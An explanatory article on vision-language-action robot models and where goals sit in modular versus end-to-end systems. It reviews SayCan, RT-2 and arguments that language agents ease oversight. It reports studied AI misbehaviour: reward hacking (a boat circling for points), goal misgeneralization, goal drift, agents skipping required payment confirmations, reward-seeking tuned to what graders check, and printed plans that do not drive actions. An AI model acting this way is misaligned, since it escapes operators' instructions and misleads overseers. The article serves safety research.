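# Vision-language-action models: planning and control trained into one network, and where goal pursuit then sits

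## How a prompted language model plans for a robot

A vision-language-action model, or VLA model, is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction as input and outputs the movements of a robot or a video game character. Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) coined the name in *RT-2* for a system they built at Google DeepMind. The usual system the year before was modular. A language model, the planner, chose the next step of the task in words, and separately built controllers turned each step into motion. The language model did not produce movements itself, and the controllers did not have to interpret a remark like "I spilled my drink".

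The difference affects where an artificial agent's goals sit. An agent pursues a goal when it chooses actions because they lead to some outcome. The outward signs are that it changes its methods when conditions change and stops once it has reached the outcome. In a modular system, one can point to the line of text that holds the goal and, usually, to the rule that ends the work. Both are harder to locate in a single network.

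### Models, policies and training

A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers inside it, its weights, and training is the process of adjusting them until the outputs fit some target. For a language model the target is text. Given the words so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next word (strictly, to each token, a word or piece of a word), and multiplying these along a text $W$ gives a probability for the whole:

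$$p(W)=\prod_{j} p(w_j \mid w_{<j})$$

Language models are usually used to generate text by repeatedly picking a likely next word. They can also score how likely a phrase written by someone else is, and the first system below depends on this. The text a user supplies is the prompt. Prompting does not change the model's weights, whereas fine-tuning changes them by continuing training on a smaller, more specific dataset. A vision-language model (VLM) takes both images and text as input and outputs text.

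In robotics, researchers train a policy, a rule that maps the robot's observations and a user's instructions to the robot's next action. Cameras and joint sensors never show the whole state of the world, so the survey *Toward Unified Robot Learning* (2026) writes the policy as $\pi(a_t \mid h_t, c)$, where the action $a_t$ depends on the history of observations $h_t$ and the task description $c$.

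Imitation learning, or behavioral cloning, starts from recordings of a task, typically with a person steering the robot, and adjusts the policy until it reproduces the recorded actions. Training doesn't take into account whether the task succeeded, except when someone has removed the bad recordings. Reinforcement learning (RL) lets the policy make its own attempts and makes actions more likely when reward follows them. *RL Token* (2026), a paper on improving robot policies by RL, notes that this practice can produce faster or more robust strategies that no demonstration contained. However, every attempt on a real robot takes time and causes wear. Most VLA models learn from examples, first from broad data and then from data for a particular task or robot, according to the review *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025).

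RL also supplies the value function, which estimates how much reward a policy will collect from the current situation onward. If the only reward is a 1 at the end of a successful attempt, the value function estimates the probability of success.

### SayCan: a language score times a chance of success

*Towards Helpful Robots* (Ichter and Hausman, 2022) reports that the language model GPT-3, when asked for help with a spilled drink, suggested using a vacuum cleaner. The suggestion is reasonable, but useless to a robot that has no vacuum cleaner or cannot work one. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) dealt with this problem by restricting the language model to scoring skills on a fixed list. Its system, SayCan, paired Google's 540-billion-parameter model PaLM with a wheeled, one-armed robot in an office kitchen.

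Each skill $\pi$ on the list has a short description $\ell_\pi$, such as "find a sponge", and a policy that carries it out. It also has an affordance function, which estimates the probability $p(c_\pi \mid s,\ell_\pi)$ that the skill will succeed from the current state $s$. Given an instruction $i$, the system goes through the whole list. For every skill it takes PaLM's probability that the description comes next, after the instruction and the steps so far, and multiplies that by the affordance. It runs the skill with the highest product:

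$$\pi_n=\arg\max_{\pi}\; p(c_\pi \mid s_n,\ell_\pi)\;\, p(\ell_\pi \mid i,\ell_{\pi_0},\dots,\ell_{\pi_{n-1}})$$

Then it adds the description of that skill to the prompt and starts over. "Done" is one of the options, and the robot stops when that option is chosen.

This example illustrates the two scores. A user says "I spilled my drink, can you help?" The robot has three skills plus "done", and no sponge is in view. The scenario and numbers are invented, except the 0.10 for "done", which is SayCan's actual setting.

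| Option | Round 1: language × chance of success | Round 2: language × chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| find a sponge | 0.30 × 0.90 = **0.270** | 0.05 × 0 = 0 |
| pick up the sponge | 0.55 × 0.05 = 0.028 | 0.80 × 0.85 = **0.680** |
| bring it to you | 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.090 | 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.090 |
| done | 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005 | 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005 |

If the robot used only the language scores, it would start by trying to pick up a sponge that isn't there. That is unlikely to succeed, so the robot looks for a sponge first. In round 2 the sponge is in view, SayCan's rule against repeating a completed skill has set "find a sponge" to zero, and picking up the sponge scores highest by a wide margin. In round 3, bringing it over scores highest. By round 4 the language score for "done" might be 0.95, which gives a combined score of 0.095, more than the 0.03 × 0.90 = 0.027 for going to find another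 sponge.

Ahn and colleagues justify the multiplication by assuming that a skill that fails makes no progress on the instruction, and that a skill that succeeds makes progress with the probability PaLM assigned to its description. The second assumption is generous, because the probability that a phrase comes next in a text differs from the probability that the skill it describes will help, and it takes a prompt to bring the two together. SayCan's prompt held 17 worked examples of requests and numbered steps. In a text-only simulator with 50 instructions, PaLM both planned and stopped correctly 10% of the time with no examples and 88% of the time with all 17. Small errors also mattered, such as a misspelled skill name or "a" in place of "an".

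The system calculates affordances differently for different skills, which the formula doesn't show. For picking up, it takes the output of a value function learned by RL in a simulator and rescales it so that 0.2 or less counts as impossible and 0.5 or more as certain. For navigation, it uses distance. Putting an object down always gets 1.0, on the grounds that PaLM already orders this step after picking up. So some of the physical common sense comes from the language model and some from constants that engineers set by hand.

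Ahn and colleagues tested 101 instructions, from single steps to errands of ten steps or more, and counted a trial as a success when two of three human raters agreed that it had succeeded. In a mock kitchen, where the skills had been trained, SayCan chose a correct sequence of skills for 84% of the instructions and carried it out for 74%. In a real office kitchen the figures were 81% and 60%. Without the affordances, correct planning in the mock kitchen fell to 67%. The language model accounted for 65% of the errors and the affordances for the rest.

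On the longest errands, the most common failure was stopping too soon, for instance after fetching one of two objects. This happened even though "done" has a fixed factor of 0.1, so its language score must be more than nine times that of any skill with a 0.9 chance of success. The stopping rule also ignores the state of the kitchen, because PaLM's score for "done" depends only on the instruction and the names of the skills already run, and the 0.1 never changes. If the gripper misses the sponge, the prompt still lists the sponge as picked up. Ahn and colleagues concede that the system cannot easily react when a skill fails despite a high value. SayCan therefore pursues its goal only in part, if the test is whether it changes means when conditions change, because its affordances respond to the scene but its judgment that the job is finished depends on a list of attempted skills.

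### Plans as programs: Code as Policies and Voyager

SayCan's planner can only order the skills it is given, so it cannot move a can "a bit to the right" unless the list includes a skill for that. Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Code as Policies*, had a language model write a Python program instead. The prompt shows a few comments with matching code, followed by the user's instruction as a new comment, and the model writes the code for it. This code calls perception functions (where is the red block?) and control functions (move the gripper there), and can set numbers such as a speed or a distance. If the program uses a function that does not exist yet, the system has the model write that too. An instruction to move right until an apple appears becomes a loop that keeps the robot moving while the object detector returns no apple, so a person can read the stopping condition before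 the robot starts. Before running a program, the system checks that it contains no import statements or calls that could execute further code. In a simulated tabletop test with 50 trials per task, Code as Policies completed 80% of multi-step tasks whose wording and objects were new to it, compared with 64% for a prompted planner that wrote its steps in plain English and 0% for a policy trained end to end on 30,000 demonstrations. The program can react to what the detector returns, but Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Robot-Learning Techniques*, class Code as Policies with systems that have no channel from execution back to the model, so the model does not rewrite a program that turns out to be wrong.

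*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) has such a channel. In it, GPT-4 plays Minecraft, a game with no fixed objective, by writing code that calls a library of ready-made game commands. The prompt states the overall goal in a sentence about discovering as many diverse things as possible. From that sentence and a text description of inventory and surroundings, GPT-4 proposes a task, such as crafting a stone shovel, and writes a program for it. Error messages and game feedback go back into the prompt for another try. A second instance of GPT-4 looks at the resulting state and judges whether the task is complete. If it is, the program enters a skill library, where later programs can call it. After four failed rounds, Voyager moves on to another task. No weights change. Voyager found 63 distinct items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the other prompted agents in the comparison.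 In one run of three it got as far as diamond tools, which it never did without the skill library. This is closer to goal pursuit than SayCan, since a failed program leads to a different one and the check concerns the outcome, although the check is only another language model's judgment.

| | SayCan | Code as Policies | Voyager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | user's instruction in the prompt | comment above the code | standing sentence in the prompt, plus a task that GPT-4 proposes |
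| Plan | skill names, added to the prompt one at a time | the program | a program for each task |
| Skills | fixed list of trained and scripted policies | perception and control functions, plus functions the model writes | game commands and a growing library of programs |
| Stopping rule | "done" has the highest product | loop conditions and the end of the program | GPT-4's verdict, or four failed rounds; no end point for the overall goal |

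Among these entries, only the policies and value functions behind SayCan's learned skills have weights that were changed by training on the task. The judgment used to fill in the entries still comes from the language model's weights, so the prompt alone does not fully specify what the system will do.

Early prompted planners may have owed most of their success to the people who wrote the functions they called. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CaP-X* with 12 models on seven simulated tasks, replacing high-level functions step by step with the basic ones that robot programmers use. Success rates fell at each step, and no model writing a single program from basic functions matched human experts, who averaged 88.5%. The models recovered much of the loss when they could see the results of their code and try again.

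In *Make Code as Policy Great Again*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use one model to write tools, each a complete motion such as pick-and-place, and a second model to call them one at a time, looking at the outcome before choosing the next. This is SayCan's loop with a far stronger model that also sees the results. Across four models and five simulated tasks, success rose from 18% when the model controlled the fingertips directly to 53% with tools. One task, swapping blocks, went from zero to nearly perfect with a tool made almost specifically for it; on the other four, success rose from 22.5% to 42.5%. Two of the models were also tested writing a program in advance with the same tools, and they succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 56% when they decided after each call. *Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports results on a wider set of 42 tasks from the same simulated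 benchmark, RoboDojo, where GPT-6 Astra averaged 22.5% without task-specific fine-tuning and the best trained policy listed averaged 19.3%.

### What never reached the controllers

In 2022 the planner was the part improving fast. When Ahn and colleagues replaced FLAN, a smaller language model, with PaLM, the rate of correct planning rose from 70% to 84% and the rate of successful execution from 61% to 74%. The better language model chose better steps but did not make the gripper any better at carrying them out, and Ahn and colleagues name the range and abilities of the skills as the system's main bottleneck. When they added skills for opening and closing drawers, SayCan planned all 21 drawer requests correctly but completed only a third of them. Most of the failures occurred because the arm did not open the drawer far enough or did not shut it.

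The imitation-trained policies behind SayCan's skills learned from 68,000 demonstrations, which operators collected with ten robots over 11 months, plus 12,000 successful episodes that the robots had produced on their own. PaLM's training text presumably covers drawers, sponges and spills at length, but PaLM passed only the names of skills to the controllers. The controllers did get a little help from language training, since a separate, frozen text encoder turned each skill's name into numbers for the policy. But when Ahn and colleagues skipped the planner and gave whole instructions directly to the imitation-trained policy, it completed none of the 101.

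Code as Policies let somewhat more of an instruction reach the robot, because the model could turn "faster" into a velocity. But Liang and colleagues note that the program can use only what the perception functions return and what the control functions accept. No function available to them could detect whether a path was "bumpy".

Brohan and colleagues objected that the low-level controllers "do not benefit from the rich semantic knowledge of Internet-scale models" during training. In *Speaking robot*, Vanhoucke (2023), then head of robotics at Google DeepMind, called the exchange between reasoning and movement an "imperfect game of telephone". He gave the example of trash, which engineers had to train earlier systems explicitly to recognize, pick up and throw away. A model trained on web data already has the concept, including the fact that a bag of chips becomes trash once somebody has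 eaten the chips. Collecting enough robot data to teach the controllers all this from scratch was not a practical alternative. VLMs learn from billions of images and words, and Brohan and colleagues thought it unlikely that robot recordings would match that soon.

By March 2023 Google had PaLM-E, a vision-language model for robots that could produce a command such as "move the blue block to the left" from an image of a scene. Lee (2026) recounts in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* that PaLM-E still needed a smaller model on the robot to turn these English commands into motion. The RT-2 team planned to remove the smaller model and train PaLM-E to control the robot directly.

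## What the separation of planner and controller was thought to guarantee

If PaLM-E controlled the robot directly, it would no longer need to produce commands in English. Those commands limited what the planner could pass on, but they also left a readable record of what the robot was supposed to be doing. In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023) based a safety argument on such records. They were concerned that humans could lose control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean an agent that can form and carry out complex long-term plans for a wide range of goals. They say little about robots, but they cite Voyager as an example of the design they favor and suggest that a model like PaLM-E could extend it to physical machines.

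### Goals and plans stored as sentences

A language agent combines a language model with files of ordinary sentences that serve as its goals, beliefs, observations and plans. A conventional program selects which sentences go into the model's prompt and determines what happens to the answer. The main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each resident starts with a short text about a job, some relationships and some goals. The program logs what the resident observes, has the language model rate the entries for importance, and gives it the important ones to use in writing a plan for the next day. A resident named Sam Moore wakes up one day with the goal of running in a local election and spends the day asking people to vote for him. Anyone can look in the files to find out why Sam spoke to a neighbor.

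The words in such a file count as a goal only because of how the program uses them. If a program stored the opposite of every task and reversed it again before acting, the file would mislead anyone who hadn't read the code. But people wrote the code and can work out from it what the words do, which nobody can do with the weights of a large network.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini claim that this design reduces or removes three problems that arise when engineers train an agent toward a mathematical objective.

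Reward misspecification occurs when the function that training maximizes differs from what the designers wanted. In one example, researchers wanted an agent to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, so the agent learned to flip the red brick over. In another, an agent steering a boat in the racing game CoastRunners received points for hitting targets along the course, so it circled in a lagoon hitting the same targets and never finished the race. With a language agent, designers would instead write "Put the red Legos on top of the blue Legos" and rely on the language model's common sense, which is enough to rule out flipping a brick as a way to stack it.

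Goal misgeneralization can occur even when the reward is correct. The agent learns to pursue something that merely accompanied the intended goal during training, and the mistake shows only when the two no longer occur together. Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in 2022 with agents that had to open chests using keys. In training there were many chests and few keys, so picking up every key was useful. In a new environment with few chests and many keys, the agents kept collecting keys as well as opening chests. Another agent was meant to find the cheese in a maze but learned to head for the upper right corner, where the cheese had usually been.

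*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes Langosco's distinction as one between how competently an agent reaches its targets and whether those targets are valid. In a new environment, a robot that drops the cup has a competence problem, whereas a robot that smoothly fetches the wrong cup may have learned the wrong goal.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that many such errors arise because rewarding an end also rewards the reliable means to it, so a trained agent can come to value the means for its own sake. By contrast, a language agent that knows it has to open chests, and that keys open them, should collect only as many keys as it needs.

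The remaining problem is uninterpretability. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use the example of Gato, a single network that DeepMind trained on text, images and games. Gato contains no sentence that states a goal or a plan, so it is hard to explain why it acts as it does. A language agent's goal and plan are written in text that people can read. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini grant that the network writing the plan is as opaque as any other, but point out that people also give intelligible reasons for their actions, even though nobody can read their neurons.

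They also put numbers on the argument. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had estimated the chance of a catastrophe from loss of control, given AGI, as a product of four probabilities. These are that safe systems are much harder to build than power-seeking ones, that some systems meet inputs that set off power-seeking, that it grows until humanity is permanently disempowered, and that this amounts to an existential catastrophe. Language agents, on their account, lower the first three:

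$$0.4\times0.65\times0.4\times0.95\approx 10\%\quad\longrightarrow\quad 0.04\times0.325\times0.04\times0.95\approx 0.05\%$$

A more cautious version of the same calculation gives 1.9%. The two philosophers divide by ten to put a number on "very substantially", and none of these reductions was measured. But the calculation shows how much the result depends on reading the plans, because the philosophers lower the third factor on the grounds that people could detect a dangerous plan and disable the agent. For an agent without readable plans, that factor should presumably go back to 0.4, which raises the optimistic estimate tenfold to about 0.5%.

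They also worried about the alternative, "sophisticated descendants of systems like Gato" that handle physical objects without stating their plans in language. RT-2, published the same year, fits that description fairly well.

### What the published replies dispute

Yum (2024), in *Language Agents and Malevolent Design*, accepts that text goals make alignment easier, but argues that a terrorist group or a rogue state could also give a powerful system its goal in a sentence. Kirk-Giannini, in *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, replies that the original claim set misuse aside and was only about humans losing control. Kirk-Giannini adds that the world with language agents has to be compared to the world without them. Many of the harms Yum lists, such as wider surveillance, depend on progress in computer vision and language models that would happen anyway.

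This seems right, but both sides of the exchange assume that the sentence in the file determines what the agent does. For robots, that assumption most needs testing. Goldstein has since raised doubts about alignment itself, and one challenge that Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne raise is that AI systems will form goals that conflict with human ones.

### Five reassurances and how a robot could lose them

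*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) treats the same issue as an engineering question about where control resides. In a typical language-model agent, ordinary software outside the model holds the permissions, stopping rules, retry instructions and memory. Developers can log what passes between the model and this software, restrict the available tools or halt the program without changing the model's weights. The paper counts VLA models among "integrated agents", which learn more of this control themselves. According to the paper, such agents should cope better with disturbances but give overseers fewer simple places to intervene.

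For robots, these arguments amount to five claims about what the modular design offered. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini directly assert the claims about goals and plans. The others come partly from their work and partly from how engineers built systems like SayCan.

| Reassurance | What the modular system offered | What would show that a VLA model had lost it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal given in text | The planner works from an instruction that people can read and replace | In an unchanged scene, a new instruction does not change what the robot tries to do |
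| Readable plan | Skill names or a program exist before the robot moves | The robot completes tasks of many steps with no written plan, or editing the plan leaves its movements the same |
| Fixed list of skills | Only the listed controllers can run | The robot produces a useful behavior that nobody listed or demonstrated |
| Language model not trained on task success | The planner's weights stay the same whether the robot succeeds or fails | Rewards for completed tasks change weights that came from the language model |
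| Parts that can be checked or replaced separately | Engineers can swap the planner and keep the controllers | New training for one ability alters another, or a new language model requires training the movements again |

A high success rate does not show that a robot is pursuing the instructed goal, because if the scene suggests only one task, a robot that ignores its instruction will still succeed. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) therefore kept the scene fixed and asked for a different visible object, and the policies mostly went for the original one. Likewise, the plan a robot prints may not be the one it acts on. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* warns that a text interface "can look more legible than it is", because a model can produce a plausible rationale that had no part in its decision. A better test is to edit the printed plan and see whether the robot's actions change.

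The fixed list of functions was already less of a limit in Code as Policies and Voyager, whose language models could write new ones. But a person can read a new function before it runs. Jena and colleagues organize their survey around this difference between systems that ship executable skills and systems that ship frozen weights. Separable parts matter for safety as well as maintenance. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini propose having a trusted model grade every plan for danger and block the bad ones. This works only if there is a plan to intercept and a second model that can judge it.

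The reassurance about training is broader than the fact Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini rely on. They consider the worry that a future language model might have goals of its own and slip them into the plans it writes for an agent. They answer that nobody tells the model its outputs drive an agent, and that its weights do not change while the agent operates. To pursue a long scheme, the model would have to leave notes in the agent's memory, where people could find them. A VLA model with frozen weights meets the second condition but not the first, since its training consists largely of producing a robot's actions. The worry about hidden goals therefore depends on what training did to the weights before deployment.

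This reassurance can also fail while the other four hold. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* points out that engineers can train a language model with RL and still place it behind the same text interface. The model may then learn when to stop or which tool to use, in which case the rules in the surrounding software determine less than they appear to.

### Keys without doors, and notes that grow

Some of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's predictions can be tested directly on language agents. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) came close to repeating the experiment with the keys. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model from OpenAI, navigate a maze drawn in text symbols, and the prompt explained the symbols for key and door. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached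 the goal in all 100 runs. With the door removed but the key left in place, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were steps toward the key. In a maze with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, it picked up the key 67% of the time. It also reached the goal slightly less often than in the same maze without a key (71.4% compared with 75.5%).

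The prediction was more right than wrong, but it was stated too confidently. The agent went for the useless key in 17% of runs, and an agent that valued keys for their own sake would presumably have done so more often. Arghal and colleagues did not train the model to favor keys, so the attraction must come from its earlier training or from the prompt's mention of them.

A goal can also generalize wrongly while it is still stored as text. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) gave five Claude models small coding tasks, asked them to prioritize speed, and had them write notes for later sessions. Depending on the model, 77 to 99% of the notes recorded speed as a standing goal, and only 32 of 575 linked it to the specific task. In later high-stakes simulations, such as payments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with these notes acted without the required confirmation in 51% of cases in one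 domain and 57% in the other, compared with under 1% without any notes.

This is close to goal misgeneralization, except that the overly broad goal is written in a file, where an inspector could find and delete it. That is an advantage, but a limited one, because reading the file does not show how broadly the agent will apply the goal. In a companion experiment with notes about skipping confirmation, the breadth of a note's wording did not consistently predict how often the agent acted unsafely. Even unedited transcripts of the earlier chore, which add no generalization of their own, raised the rate of unsafe actions to between 10% and 60% in two of the models.

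Some of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's own examples also count against their argument. Their cases of reward misspecification include language models that learned from human approval to adjust their answers to what a user seems to believe. Their cases of goal misgeneralization include InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, explaining how to steal without getting caught. A language agent depends on models like these to interpret its sentences. Stating a goal in English saves engineers from writing a new objective function for each task, but the model that interprets the goal has still been shaped by the objective functions used to train it.

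### Was the goal ever outside the weights?

The main objection to this contrast is that the planner's skill at matching means to ends was always in its weights, and the prompt only chose the end. Andreas (2022) gives a reason to expect this in *Language Models as Agent Models*. People write for purposes, so a model that infers the writer's purpose can better predict the next word. Andreas surveys evidence that even the error-prone models of the time formed representations of beliefs and goals and used them when generating text. In SayCan, for example, the knowledge of what sponges are for came from PaLM rather than the prompt. On this view, a VLA model changes less than it seems to, because much of what we would call goal pursuit was already in the planner's network in 2022.

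The reply is that an operator can still read and change a goal supplied in text. An operator who replaces "bring me a sponge" with "go back to the charger" doesn't need to know how the network represents sponges. If the same competence serves whatever goal the operator types, the operator loses little control by having that competence in the weights. This reply seems right, but it depends on the network following the new instruction, and networks can fail to do so in known ways.

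Over a long run, an agent can drift from the goal written in its prompt. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) tested agents whose system prompt, the standing instruction at the start, set a goal for a long simulation. After a phase spent on an instrumental goal, the goal the agents stated had shifted from the one in the prompt, and the shift was greater when the phase was longer. Their behavior drifted too, so the prompt, though unchanged, no longer described what they were doing. The agents' statements mostly matched their behavior, so asking an agent about its goal was still informative.

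In *RoboThink* (2026), a vision-language model monitors a robot and corrects the instruction when the robot is pursuing the wrong goal. The instruction can be changed at any time, but the policy can follow the new one only from states that resemble those in its training. A robot in the middle of the wrong task is usually not in such a state, so it retraces its motion to a familiar position before starting again.

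### Three things that "goal pursuit in the weights" can mean

Suppose engineers have trained a kitchen robot to clear tables, and a user tells it to leave the cups where they are. If training gave the robot only the ability to carry out goals it is given, it leaves the cups, and would use the same skill to move them if asked. If training gave it a lasting preference for cleared tables, it takes the cups away regardless. If training gave it a drive to obtain reward, it leaves the cups if it expects a grader to check whether it followed the instruction, and clears them if it expects a grader to count what is left on the table.

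These robots would have behaved alike in training, where every instruction was to clear the table. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* makes the general point that AI systems with nearly identical behavior in training can produce radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on what motivated that behavior.

Competence is the least worrying of these for oversight, but a model that has a skill may not use it toward the goal in the prompt. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures each model's ability on subtasks and then checks how much of that ability the model uses toward a given goal. Most models did not use all of it. A robot policy can also move competently toward the wrong goal. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026), a policy followed the wrong object to its new position.

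A standing disposition does not need a reward that names it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) illustrates this with a small policy that chooses from a fixed set of actions. Reward depended only on a hidden quality of each action, but the researchers gave the actions a trait that was correlated with that quality. The trait became more common under training when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. The paper explains this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. If $z$ is the amount of the trait in an action and $w$ is the factor by which a training step multiplies that action's probability, the average trait changes by

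$$\Delta\bar z=\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)$$

So any behavior that tends to accompany reward becomes more common, as key collecting did, as long as some of the available actions show it. Imitation learning can have a similar effect without reward. If the blue cup is the target in every demonstration, a policy can copy the demonstrations perfectly by reaching for blue things.

To seek reward, the network must also represent what its grader will score. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* still considers reward-seeking a natural hypothesis, because reward is a simple goal and pursuing it directly involves no unnecessary reasoning about means. Changing the instruction cannot isolate this drive, because a reward-seeker that expects the grader to check instructions will follow the new one. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) instead trains the model further on invented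 documents, so that it believes the grader favors one thing and the users or developers another, and then tests whose preference it follows. A policy that has only copied demonstrations receives no reward in its robot training, so it would have to inherit such a drive from the language model inside it.

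## Turning movements into tokens: RT-2 and OpenVLA

Brohan and colleagues built RT-2 by taking vision-language models that could already answer questions about pictures and training them further to copy recorded robot movements. They wrote each movement as a short string of numbers, so a model built to output text could output movements too, without any new parts added to the network.

The recordings and the numbering scheme came from an earlier policy. In *RT-1*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained a network of 35 million parameters on about 130,000 successful demonstrations, which operators had recorded in kitchens with 13 robots over 17 months. RT-1 succeeded 97% of the time on the roughly 700 instructions it had practiced, and it also served as the controller under SayCan's planner on errands of up to 50 steps. But it had little general knowledge. Its vision network had learned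 from labeled photographs, and a separate sentence encoder turned the instruction into numbers. RT-2 kept the demonstrations and replaced the network with a VLM of up to 55 billion parameters.

### From a camera image to eight numbers

At every step, RT-2 receives a camera image and a question in a fixed format, such as "what action should the robot take to pick up the sponge?" It outputs eight integers. The first is a flag that can end the attempt, the next three change the gripper's position along three axes, the following three change its rotation, and the last sets how far it opens. Brohan and colleagues define the movement numbers as changes from the gripper's current position and angle, although Lee describes them as coordinates for the gripper to reach. TensorFlow, the Google software project that distributes the RT-1 recordings, also lists a "commanded end-effector displacement",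 where the end-effector is the gripper.

Apart from the flag, these are continuous quantities, whereas a language model chooses from a finite list of tokens. Brohan and colleagues therefore divide the range of each quantity into 256 bins of equal width and number them from 0 to 255. If a movement $a$ can lie anywhere from $a_{\min}$ up to $a_{\max}$, its bin number $u$, and the movement $\hat a$ that the robot gets back from that number, are

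$$u=\left\lfloor 256\,\frac{a-a_{\min}}{a_{\max}-a_{\min}}\right\rfloor,\qquad \hat a=a_{\min}+\left(u+\tfrac12\right)\frac{a_{\max}-a_{\min}}{256}$$

with the very top of the range going into bin 255. The second formula returns the middle of the bin, which is the rule in PyTorch's *UniformActionTokenizer*, a public implementation of the scheme. Rounding a movement this way changes it by at most half the width of a bin.

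Each bin number then needs a token. PaLI-X, one of the two VLMs the team used, already had a single token for every integer up to 1,000. PaLM-E did not, so the team overwrote its 256 least used tokens to represent the bins. Decimal numbers were another option, but they use more tokens per movement, as Brohan and colleagues note in lecture slides.

Nothing so far stops the model from generating an English answer to the question. During robot tasks, the system therefore restricts the model's output to valid action tokens, though the model can still use the full vocabulary for ordinary questions about images. This ensures that the robot can execute every output, but not that the movement is sensible. It also prevents the model from producing a clarifying question or a refusal in words.

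Once the robot has moved, RT-2 gets the same question with a new image, and a task can take dozens of rounds. The 55-billion-parameter version runs one to three rounds per second, and a 5-billion-parameter version about five. The larger models needed more computing power than a robot carries, so the team ran RT-2 in a data center and sent the commands over a network. SayCan's prompt listed the sponge as picked up even when the gripper had missed it. RT-2's loop avoids this weakness because the next image would show the sponge still on the counter.

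### One action, decoded

Brohan and colleagues give "1 143 129 123 145 114 115 127" as an example action for a robot asked to bring a drink. They do not give the ranges needed to convert these numbers into distances. The table is based on the assumptions that RT-2 uses limits Google has used for RT-1, whose binning it shares, and that the displacements are in meters.

| Number | Quantity | Assumed range | Decoded value |
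|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | flag | – | continue |
| 143 | position, x | −2 to 2 m | +24.2 cm |
| 129 | position, y | −2 to 2 m | +2.3 cm |
| 123 | position, z | −2 to 2 m | −7.0 cm |
| 145 | rotation about x | −90° to 90° | +12.3° |
| 114 | rotation about y | −90° to 90° | −9.5° |
| 115 | rotation about z | −90° to 90° | −8.8° |
| 127 | gripper | −1 to 1 | about 0, the middle of the range |

The second number is 143. A range of 4 meters divided into 256 bins makes each bin 1.56 cm wide, so the middle of bin 143 lies at −2 + 143.5 × 0.015625 = 0.242 meters. If x points forward and z points up, as is usual in robotics, the gripper moves forward and somewhat down while turning a little, which is plausible for an arm that has started to reach for a can. The flag at the start of the string, 1, presumably means "continue", because every string in the paper begins with 1, including those for robots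 that have barely started.

With these ranges, the rounding error can reach 0.8 cm in position and 0.35° in rotation. An error of 8 mm matters when the robot is handling a pen. Most of the error comes from the range being wider than necessary, since no arm moves two meters in a third of a second. A range of −20 to 20 cm would keep the error below 1 mm with the same 256 bins.

### The loss, and what it leaves out

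Training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to make the recorded tokens more probable. For one recorded action with the tokens $u_1,\dots,u_8$, the loss is

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=-\sum_{k=1}^{8}\log p_\theta\left(u_k\mid \text{image},\ \text{instruction},\ u_1,\dots,u_{k-1}\right)$$

A recorded token adds 0.69 to the loss if the network gives it a probability of 0.5, and nothing if the network gives it a probability of 1. This is the ordinary next-token loss of a language model, which Brohan and colleagues note is also the loss of behavioral cloning. The loss treats the bins as unrelated symbols. If the demonstrator's movement fell in bin 143, a network that predicts bin 142 gets the same loss as one that predicts bin 20, although the first would have moved the arm almost correctly. The network has to learn from the data that neighboring bins are similar.

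No term in the loss depends on whether the robot ended up holding the can. So at this stage the reassurance that nobody trains the language model on task success is still true in a narrow sense. Training does change the model's weights so that it produces robot actions, but it doesn't reward the model for completing tasks.

RT-2 also learns when to stop from the same loss. Unlike SayCan's score for "done", RT-2's stop flag depends on the current image, so the policy can in principle keep going until the can is in the gripper. But an engineer could find and change SayCan's constant of 0.1, whereas if RT-2 tended to stop too early, that tendency would be somewhere in its billions of weights, learned from when operators ended their recordings.

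### What the web data added

Brohan and colleagues compared RT-2 with RT-1 and other policies trained on the same robot data, in about 6,000 trials. One of these, VC-1, starts from a vision network trained on images for robotics, without language. Another, MOO, is closer to a modular system, because a VLM only marks the relevant object in the image and a policy like RT-1 chooses the actions. The table gives success rates in percent.

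| Policy | Practiced tasks | New objects, backgrounds and rooms | Symbols, reasoning and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| VC-1 | 63 | 10 | 11 |
| MOO | 75 | 35 | not tested |
| RT-1 | 92 | 32 | 17 |
| RT-2 from PaLI-X, 55 billion parameters | 91 | 62 | 60 |
| RT-2 from PaLM-E, 12 billion parameters | 93 | 62 | 40 |

On tasks from the robot data, an RT-2 model over a thousand times the size of RT-1 performed no better. In unfamiliar conditions, RT-2 succeeded about twice as often as RT-1. The PaLM-E version's result there calls for some caution, because its earlier training included robot images that can resemble the test scenes, though no low-level actions. Success also varied widely across these conditions. The PaLI-X version scored 96% against easy new backgrounds but 35% at an office desk with monitors and a keyboard.

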